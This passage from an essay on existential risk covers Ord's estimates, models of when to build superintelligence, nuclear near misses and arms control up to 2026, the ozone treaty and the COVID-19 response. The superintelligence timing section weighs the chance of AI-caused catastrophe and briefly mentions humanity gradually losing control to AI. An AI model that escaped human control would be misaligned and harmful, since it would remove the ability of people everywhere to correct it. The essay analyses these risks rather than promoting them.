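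None of these groups has a record of accuracy on questions like this. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and many specialists presumably entered the field because they were already worried. Estimates can also agree without being independent. Specialists surveyed in 2008 gave a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, close to Ord's estimate of total existential risk, but Ord later worked in the same Oxford institute as the two men who ran the survey, so they may have influenced his estimate.

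### Sorting the same risks by cause

Most rows of Ord's table name a technology or something people do with one. Because the risks are categorized this way, anyone who adds up the rows will conclude that technology is the main danger.

One could sort the same imagined disasters by the human limitation behind them, whether rivalry, malice, carelessness or ignorance. Nuclear war would mostly go under rivalry. An engineered plague would go under malice if somebody released it on purpose and under carelessness if it leaked. The AI risk would be split between companies that hurried and researchers who did not know how to make the system safe. The total risk would still be one in six, but human limitations would seem responsible for nearly all of it.

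Ord partly provides this second table with what he calls risk factors. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a forum post, defines a risk factor as something that affects several other existential risks. To measure one, Ord compares the total risk as things stand with what it would be if the factor were as small as possible. He guesses that about a tenth of the total would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another this century. His total is one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. That is about seventeen times the 0.1 per cent in the nuclear war row. Great powers at war might also develop engineered diseases or rush the development of AI.

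Risk factors such as war cannot be added to the table as extra rows, because the AI risk that comes from war would then count under both AI and war. The shares in the worked example overlapped in a similar way.

Ord's total also assumes that humanity will recognize the danger and make serious efforts to reduce it. If people carry on as usual, he thinks the risk is about twice as high, or one in three. About half of the risk in that case therefore comes from people's failure to respond, even though nearly all of it involves technology.

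In his 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn. These changes were social rather than technological. With AI, he saw both social and technological changes. The world's largest companies had joined the race, but the leading systems were now language models, which had learned a great deal about human values from human writing. He thought the remaining problem was making them care about those values.

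He thought climate risk had fallen, for two reasons. People were emitting less carbon than the worst projections assumed, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which made the extreme cases seem less likely. This finding lowered the risk estimate without changing the climate, so a lower estimate doesn't always mean that people have become wiser.

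### When to build a superintelligence

Suppose that a superintelligence, if all went well, could protect people from every other existential risk. Building it would be a step risk, and the dangers people faced while they waited would be a state risk. Let *b* be the state risk per year, and let *s*(*T*) be the chance that a superintelligence built in year *T* causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity has to survive until year *T* and then survive the step, so its chance of surviving both is:

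*P*(*T*) = *e*^(−*bT*) × (1 − *s*(*T*))

Each year of waiting reduces the first factor by a fraction *b*, but it may increase the second by giving researchers time to make AI safer. Waiting improves the chance of survival as long as:

(yearly fall in *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) > *b*

The division by 1 − *s* reflects how much people have to lose while they wait. A plague that ended humanity before the launch would make no difference in cases where the launch would have ended it anyway. People therefore have less to lose from a year's delay when the launch is more dangerous.

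Suppose the risk from building AI, *s*, is 10 per cent and falls by half a percentage point a year. Waiting one year then raises the chance of surviving that step by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56 per cent. If the yearly risk while waiting, *b*, is 0.1 per cent, people should wait. After 20 years the risk from building AI would be gone, and their overall chance of survival would be about 98 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if they built at once. If *b* is 1 per cent, they should build now, because waiting 20 years would lower their chance of survival to about 82 per cent.

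Suppose each year of safety research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, which is probably more realistic than equal gains every year until no risk remains. It is then best to build when *s* has fallen to roughly *b* ÷ (*b* + 0.1). If *b* is 0.1 per cent, that is a step risk of about 1 per cent, which would take more than 20 years to reach. If *b* is 1 per cent, it is about 9 per cent, which would take only a year or two.

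This creates a conflict between a single government and humanity. A government that fears a nuclear attack may estimate its own risk of destruction at 1 per cent a year, even if the risk to the species is only 0.1 per cent. It would then build AI with a 9 per cent chance of killing everyone, when humanity as a whole should wait until that chance fell to about 1 per cent.

Coordination affects both *b* and *s*. If states cooperate more, *b* falls and waiting becomes safer. If developers cooperate more, they can share safety research and agree not to cut corners, so *s* may start lower and fall faster. In a divided world, *b* might be 1 per cent and *s* 30 per cent, with *s* falling by only 0.2 points a year because everyone is racing. Here *b* is above the threshold of 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29 per cent, so people should build at once, which gives them a 70 per cent chance of survival. In the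 earlier example with low state risk, people could reach 98 per cent by waiting.

Macías's argument for building AGI quickly resembles the case for building in the divided world. But the model supports building quickly there only because people in that world have already lost most of what they could have gained by coordinating.

The model also treats superintelligence as a single event that ends all other dangers. If people lost control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, part of the risk from AI would keep accumulating after *T*, and the benefit of building early would be smaller.

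### The model with real estimates

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made a similar comparison using Ord's figures. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, between Ord's 10 per cent, which assumes serious work on safety, and the 90 per cent or more that McAleese thought possible without such work. He assumed that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

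The natural risks in Ord's table total about 0.0001 per cent a year, and the risk from nuclear war is about 0.001 per cent a year. On these figures, delaying AI by a year reduces the risk from AI about a thousand times as much as it increases the risk from nuclear war.

McAleese thinks the best argument for building sooner is that an aligned superintelligence might contain the dangers of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. But Ord's estimates for all risks other than AI add up to about 9 per cent a century, or 0.09 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. With McAleese's figures, building sooner is better in the timing model only if this yearly risk, *b*, exceeds 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 per cent, which is about twenty times higher. The risk may not be spread evenly, however, and *b* could rise above 2 per cent almost immediately if someone published a cheap way to make a deadly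 virus.

A delay could also make AI more dangerous. If chips kept improving while developers held back, AI could advance suddenly when they started again, a problem that McAleese and others call a hardware overhang. He says a war could also raise the risk from AI, while cognitive enhancement could lower it. He fears a race because the builders of a safe superintelligence have to solve two problems, making it intelligent and aligning it, whereas careless rivals have to solve only the first. He compares this to nuclear fusion, which physicists used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but have not yet turned into a practical source of electricity.

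All these figures are guesses, but the decision depends more on how the risks compare than on how large they are. The superforecasters of 2022 thought AI much less dangerous than McAleese did, but they also thought the other dangers were small. Their median estimates imply a roughly 0.6 per cent chance of extinction from all other causes by 2100, or less than 0.01 per cent a year. If a year's research removed a tenth of their 0.38 per cent risk from AI, that risk would fall by about 0.04 percentage points, so waiting would still reduce the total risk. But a reduction that small might not justify the other harms of delay, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

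### Counting the people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so in his view building one is more like having a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal than like playing Russian roulette.

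Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building a superintelligence immediately with never building one. An average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below one third.

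People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom models this choice in almost the same way as above, but the yearly risk of waiting is now the ordinary death rate. With 40 years of life left on average, that is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, 25 times the lower value of *b* in the earlier example. At that rate, it is no longer worth waiting for a 10 per cent step risk to fall by half a point a year. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom's paper and a case for delay therefore comes from whose lives are counted, rather than from estimates of how dangerous AI is.

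The table gives his results when the initial risk is 50 per cent. The columns differ in how much of the remaining risk a year's research removes, and each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Build at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| Future years count for less, by 3% a year | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 3.9 years |
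| Life after success is twice as good | Build at once | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 3.6 years |

In the first row, the wait is longest when research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting is pointless if research is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is fast. In the slow-research column, the best waiting time depends heavily on people's values. A person who discounts the future at 3 per cent a year should wait 29 years, but should build at once if life afterwards would be twice as good.

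The case for building superintelligence quickly also weakens if medicine improves without it. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline could be cut by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most people would live to see it. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold might help achieve this, although he expects new treatments to spread slowly because they need long clinical trials.

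He expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have a system that is ready to use, because they can then test the system itself. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards that point, then pausing for a few months or years before putting the system fully to work. The length of the pause should depend on test results.

This plan requires companies to show restraint when they have the most to gain by going ahead. The company with the first such system would have to hold it back while others caught up, and Bostrom thinks that whoever leads is only a few months ahead. He finds a voluntary pause by the leader relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban might push the work into military programmes, and a worldwide ban might become permanent or need oppressive enforcement. But if the lead is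 three months, a competitor would catch up long before a two-year pause ended. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement between rivals, which brings back the dangers he wants to avoid.

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said he had also planned to ask which timing would minimize existential risk, but had put this off to later work that "might never get done". Most of the 170,000 daily deaths come from disease and ageing, which kill individuals without threatening the species, so his willingness to accept a high risk from AI is not evidence that human limitations are a greater existential danger than AI.

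In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper favours rushing towards superintelligence while letting him disown that conclusion as merely the result of one way of counting. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the huge number of possible future lives makes extinction uniquely bad. If future people count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of those now alive, and ordinary deaths are no longer the main harm of waiting. Bostrom openly states that the paper counts only people now alive, so he does not mislead a careful reader. Häggström worries that policymakers and company heads may act on the result and ignore this restriction.

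Häggström also doubts that living people want what the models assume. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom allows for only a little caution in the last row of the table. With those settings, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, he would still build AI at once if the initial risk were 5 per cent. He considers people's concern for their relatives, and expects the wishes of grandparents and grandchildren roughly to cancel out, but he leaves out concern for people not yet born.

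Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Such a rule would hurt some people. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. A majority that voted for delay might thus take away a dying minority's only chance of survival. But a delay leaves people with the risks they already had, whereas a launch imposes a new risk of death on everyone, including those who voted against it. Holding a worldwide vote and making every developer obey the result would also take far more coordination than the world has now.

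## The nuclear record since 1945

For most of the period since 1945, nuclear weapons technology has changed less than the people in charge of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles by 1960, and leaders, alliances, procedures and officers have changed many times since. If the danger rose and fell with those changes, human conduct explains much of the variation. That would still not show how much danger the weapons add, because the comparison includes no years without them.

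Nuclear hardware changed somewhat after 1945. Missiles cut the warning time for an attack from hours to about half an hour or less, and engineers later put coded locks on many warheads.

### Why near misses are hard to count

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though at least two rivals have had them since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since that test would have been 93 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 3 per cent about 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent or more, but it is only weak evidence for 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent.

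Near misses are more numerous than wars, but they are hard to use as data because governments keep them secret and witnesses often speak decades later, if at all. It is also unclear which events to count. When an operator dismisses a false alarm within a minute, people will disagree about whether the system nearly failed or worked.

Suppose three safeguards stand between an alarm and a war, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, one alarm in a thousand leads to war. If a single cause can disable all three, such as a belief among the officers that war has already begun, the figure could be close to one in ten. Anyone who uses near misses to estimate the risk of war has to guess how independent the remaining safeguards were, because nobody can rerun the event.

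### A submarine off Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the American navy blockaded Cuba to stop further Soviet missiles from arriving. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines to the area, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted one of them, B-59, on 27 October. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) mentions repeated use of signalling depth charges, small explosives used to order a submarine to surface.

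The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, lists extreme heat and equipment breakdowns among the dangers aboard the submarines. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

Both navies made matters worse. Moscow had sent submarines to sea with nuclear weapons and could barely reach their crews. American forces harassed the submarines without knowing about the weapons. Washington had told Moscow what the signalling charges meant, but Soviet captains later said that nobody had told them.

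The best-known account of what the officers did comes from Vadim Orlov, who was aboard. In his recollection, printed in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted the political officer and a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov, and surfaced.

According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov placed the danger at a different moment, after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He said the captain, Savitsky, might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. Arkhipov played down both his own role and how close Savitsky came to using the torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded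 another submarine in the group, later said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, but a signalman was blocking the ladder, and the delay gave Arkhipov time to see that the Americans were signalling. Ketov was not aboard, so his account is second-hand.

In each account, the outcome depended on a few exhausted men. The National Interest's *Exposed*, a popular retelling, adds that firing would normally have required only two officers' approval, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard that submarine.

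### A false alarm and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. The Soviet Union had put the system into service before it was reliable, and in a tense year. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

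Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had been far from certain. He expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five, he distrusted the new satellite warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping up his log. Some specialists on Soviet forces, including Pavel Podvig, doubt that a satellite warning without radar confirmation would have led to a launch, so Petrov may have been one of several safeguards rather than the last.

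The equipment worked in the Norwegian rocket incident. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it, but its flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. A single missile was a plausible opening move, since one high-altitude explosion could blind the radars before a larger attack.

Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. Their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase open within minutes. He and his advisers waited, and the trackers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some analysts think Yeltsin exaggerated the danger when he spoke about it the next day. But it probably helped that the Cold War was over, because a Soviet leader in 1983 would have had more reason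 to believe that the Americans were attacking.

### When a person was the safeguard

Petrov's case is a problem for the view that people are the weak part of the system, because he caught a machine's mistake. Engineers built the machine and officials hurried it into use, but if that made the mistake a human limitation, every technical fault would be one.

Human judgement varies. Savitsky and Arkhipov were on the same submarine and had much the same information, yet by most accounts Arkhipov was much calmer. A system that is safe only when the right person is on duty has a weakness, even if that person performs admirably. Survivorship bias also makes people look more reliable than they are, because the stories that reach us are mostly about good judgement.

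People who blame technology also have a good argument. Nuclear missiles force someone to decide within minutes, without sleep or reliable information, what governments used to take weeks to decide. Software may soon play a larger part in that decision. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into nuclear command and control. Later experiments with AI models in war games bear on whether software would be as restrained as people.

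### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Perrow called these systems complex because their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex, but people have time to correct a mistake in one department. A missile warning system is both complex and tightly coupled.

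Other researchers, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, replied that organizations can run dangerous systems very safely. They credited duplicate safeguards, constant training and a habit of learning from small errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. These forces seemed to support the optimists, since they were well funded and disciplined and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

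Scott Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong one, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them from taking off.

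He also found that an extra safeguard could add a new danger. The Air Force worried that a Soviet attack might destroy its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, before the radar could report the attack, so it kept a bomber circling nearby to watch. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, it would have looked to distant commanders like a real attack.

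Organizations did learn from some of this. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons after the crash at Thule. Both countries run risk reduction centres day and night. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that the centres helped reassure the Kremlin about American intentions on 11 September 2001.

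This kind of learning mostly removes causes that people have already seen, but Perrow expects the next accident to have a new cause. Scott Sagan added that organizations often learn the wrong lesson because the people who know about a mistake are the ones who would be blamed for it. Petrov's reprimand, for example, gave other officers little reason to be candid.

Still, tight coupling is partly a choice. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that in 2026 the United States, Russia, Britain and France keep about 2,100 warheads ready for use at short notice. They think that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and that India does too, with few exceptions. A false alarm in South Asia should therefore leave more time to reconsider, though missiles there have less distance to cover. The physics of the bomb is the same in all six countries.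 Normal-accident theory, often taken as a case against technology, here supports changing how people keep the weapons.

### Why rational states keep the danger going

Some governments keep warheads ready to launch, even if storage is safer, because they fear that an enemy could destroy stored weapons before anyone could fetch them. This readiness protects a country against a surprise attack, but it exposes everyone to the risk of a launch by mistake.

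Two rival countries can each have reason to acquire nuclear weapons even if both would be safer without them. Suppose that an unarmed country faces a 5 per cent chance each year of attack by a nuclear-armed rival. If it arms too, neither side dares to attack deliberately, and the risk falls to 0.5 per cent a year, all of it from accidents and misjudgement. If the rival is unarmed, having nuclear weapons gives the country an advantage. Each side therefore does better by arming, whatever the other does. But if both arm, they face about a 32 per cent chance of nuclear war over 77 years, a risk they would avoid if neither had nuclear weapons.

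The numbers in the example are invented. Neither government has reasoned badly, and cleverer leaders would reach the same answer. To get the better outcome, each government would need a way to check that the other had disarmed, or less reason to fear the other. The fishing fleet has the same kind of coordination failure, but with lower stakes, since a crew that wrongly trusts its rivals loses only its catch.

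The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that some of the danger is deliberate. No sane leader would start a war that destroys their own country, so a direct threat to do so is hard to believe. But a leader can credibly take steps that might get out of hand, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Sending a fleet to stop ships near Cuba was one example. Better control of accidents would make such steps safer but also less frightening to the other side.

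Defenders of nuclear weapons answer that the example leaves out their main benefit, which is deterring war between great powers. The great powers have not fought one another directly on a large scale since the Korean War, and another world war, even a conventional one, might kill tens of millions. This benefit may justify some risk for the nuclear-armed states, but countries with no say in the matter bear the risk too. Deterrence also does not always prevent fighting. SIPRI says that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, although both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

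### What agreements achieved

Governments have nevertheless cooperated more than this reasoning suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Most others promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build them, in return for the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had made, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

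A 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. A full ban followed in 1996 and has never come into force, but only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. That restraint is weakening. In 2025 Donald Trump said that the United States would immediately restart testing after a pause of more than 30 years, as The Nightly's *Trump and Xi ease off the trade war* reported, and American officials have accused China of testing in secret.

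According to Kristensen and colleagues, the number of warheads fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a drop of 83 per cent. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, and it followed better relations between Washington and Moscow rather than any invention that made the bombs obsolete. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces two major treaties, of 1987 and 1991, partly to a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

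Technology could also hinder disarmament. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but their talks broke down over a proposed American missile shield. Even a defensive shield could be a threat, because a country that had one might hope to strike first and survive the retaliation.

An 83 per cent cut in warheads lowered the danger by a smaller proportion, since a few hundred could still kill tens of millions of people. The total now falls only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available to armed forces, about 9,745, is rising again. If particular institutions had created the danger, it should have stayed lower after the Soviet Union dissolved. It has returned under other leaders, which fits better with the view that rivalry creates it.

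### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

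Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, arguing against an extension. He said that a treaty with only one nuclear power made no sense while China was building up its forces and Russia had shorter-range weapons that the treaty did not cover. China replies that its arsenal is far smaller. It has about 620 warheads, while Russia has 4,400 available for use and the United States 3,700. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

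Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, describes a collision between three sets of contradictory goals. For example, if the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none. Neither demand is foolish, since each government would be preparing for the worst case.

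On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. Daryl Kimball's editorial for the association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result "woefully insufficient" and says that no negotiations are under way. The association campaigns for disarmament, and the American government says that it gave Russia and China detailed proposals earlier in the year. But there is good reason to doubt the new dialogue, because five nuclear powers have held a similar one since 2010 without tangible results.

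Smaller agreements look more likely. The United States and Russia already warn each other before certain missile launches, and so do China and Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests extending this to all three, which would reduce the chance of an alarm like the one in 1995, provided the warnings reach radar crews. Governments can give such warnings with little effort and without giving up any weapons. The trend in limiting the weapons themselves is poor. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects the world total to start growing in the coming years and reports that a third consecutive review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has ended without an agreed final document.

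### Why the ozone agreement worked

Governments did much better with the chemicals that destroy ozone. They agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, and within a few years decided to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol. Production has almost stopped, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

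A common and partly true explanation is that industry had substitutes, but the prospect of an agreement helped to create the substitutes that made it cheap to carry out. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and took it up again when rules seemed to be coming. Coordination also mattered because the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund paid poorer countries to change over.

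Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals was easier than nuclear disarmament would be. The American government estimated that the country would gain far more from cutting these chemicals than it spent, even if it acted alone. A country that gave up its old refrigerators did not become vulnerable to one that kept them. Small-scale cheating brought little benefit, and monitoring stations could detect large-scale cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned gas. Other scientists traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. A few dozen hidden warheads would be harder to find, and they would give a country a great advantage if all other warheads were gone.

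The same difference appears in the nuclear agreements. States stopped testing in the atmosphere when they could test underground instead, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of missiles while keeping others that could reach the same targets. States seldom gave up a nuclear capability they could not replace. South Africa did, but only as its regional wars and the Cold War were ending, when it had less to fear. If anything can replace a nuclear weapon, it is having neighbours who pose no threat. Britain and France have been able to destroy each other's cities for more than half a century, but neither fears an attack from the other.

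## The pandemic record

Natural pathogens arise without technology, so pandemics should be the strongest case for blaming human limitations. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, long before modern transport. But its victims had little chance of stopping it, because they did not know what caused it. By 2020 scientists could identify a new virus within days, yet the World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic still caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. That was a global catastrophe, though it killed only about 0.2 per cent of humanity. How far human limitations were to blame depends on what governments could have done and when they knew enough to do it.

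### From the first cases to a pandemic

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the first months of the pandemic in detail. The WHO set up the panel at its member states' request, under Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia.

Governments had received plenty of warnings. SARS, a related disease, infected about 8,100 people in 2003 and killed 774. After the influenza pandemic of 2009, at least 11 panels and commissions recommended reforms, most of which governments ignored. One commission asked in 2016 for an extra $4.5 billion a year, which over a century would come to less than a tenth of the $6 trillion it thought pandemics might cost in that time.

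| Date | What happened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| 24–31 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample to a laboratory, the city warns its hospitals, and the WHO hears of the outbreak | None |
| 2–11 January 2020 | Chinese laboratories sequence the virus, but the first sequence becomes public only on 11 January | Information |
| 20 January | Chinese experts publicly confirm that the virus spreads between people | Information |
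| 22–30 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits, and the WHO declares an emergency a week later | Coordination |
| February | Most governments wait | Motivation |
| March and April | Governments compete for masks and other supplies, and 75 countries restrict exports | Coordination |

Some of the early ignorance was nobody's fault. People with SARS did not infect others until several days after they fell ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them in time. But people with COVID-19 could spread it before they had symptoms, which nobody could have known in December 2019.

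But some people held information back. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the new disease, much as Petrov's superiors had reprimanded Petrov. The WHO told governments that the virus might spread between people, but the Independent Panel thinks the WHO should have told them to assume that it did until the evidence showed otherwise.

A lack of information explains little of the delay after 30 January. By then, China had reported 170 deaths, 18 other countries had cases, and the WHO's committee had said that strong measures could still interrupt the spread. The panel nevertheless calls February "a lost month". It thinks most governments did not fully appreciate the threat, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain.

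If infections in an epidemic double every four days, a government that waits four weeks to act faces 128 times as many. But a leader who closes schools in time may never be able to show that the closure was necessary, while everyone can see the harm it did. Delaying can therefore be safer for a politician even when it is worse for the country.

Countries also have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak. Everyone benefits from an early warning, but the country that gives it may lose trade and tourists. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. The export restrictions of 2020 were similar, because each government was protecting its own hospitals but together they made the shortage worse.

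The same virus had very different effects in different places. The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early and tried to stop the spread completely did much better than those that waited. The early group included South Korea, New Zealand, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, several of which had rebuilt their health agencies after SARS. Being an island helped New Zealand, but Thailand and Vietnam have long land borders, so geography cannot explain all the difference. The successful countries relied on testing, contact tracing and quarantine, which other governments could also have used.

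### Fast vaccines, slow deliveries

Vaccine development went far better than most people expected. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against likely epidemics, was already paying for candidates on 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. In April, experts considered 12 to 18 months an optimistic estimate for developing a vaccine. Britain authorized a fully tested one in early December, less than 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence became public. The mumps vaccine, usually cited as the previous record, had taken about four years.

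This achievement took organization as well as science. Governments and charities had founded the coalition in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how slowly vaccines arrived. Researchers could draw on decades of work on HIV, Ebola and cancer, and the American government had spent $14 billion on vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year, about as many as the pandemic had caused by then.

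Distribution was much slower and less equal. Several rich countries ordered enough doses to vaccinate their populations twice over, though they had some excuse because they ordered before anyone knew which vaccines would work. COVAX, an international scheme to supply vaccines to every country, aimed to buy 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but by mid-March that year it had shipped only 30 million. The WHO also created a pool in which companies could share patents and manufacturing knowledge. Forty-one countries supported it, but a year later it had received no contributions.

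Governments answer to their own voters, so few would send doses abroad while their citizens were still waiting. Faster vaccine development shortened the wait for everyone, but people in poor countries still had to wait until richer customers had finished buying.

### Preparedness scores and public trust

Before the pandemic, experts scored countries on how well they could detect and respond to an outbreak. The United States scored highest overall on one such measure, the Global Health Security Index, yet it had one of the highest death rates among rich countries.

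Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, checked whether such scores predicted what happened in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They estimated how many people caught the virus and what fraction of those infected died. They adjusted the infection rates for things governments could not quickly change, such as climate, altitude, population density and income, and the death rates for age and health. They then compared the results with 12 measures of preparedness, 7 of health-care capacity, and 10 of social and political conditions.

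The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infections or deaths per infection, and neither did democracy, economic inequality or trust in science. Trust in government, however, accounted for 7.4 per cent of the variation in infection rates. Trust in other people, measured by the share who agreed that most people can be trusted, accounted for 16.5 per cent. About 61 per cent of the variation remained unexplained. Trust had no association with deaths per infection, which depended largely on age.

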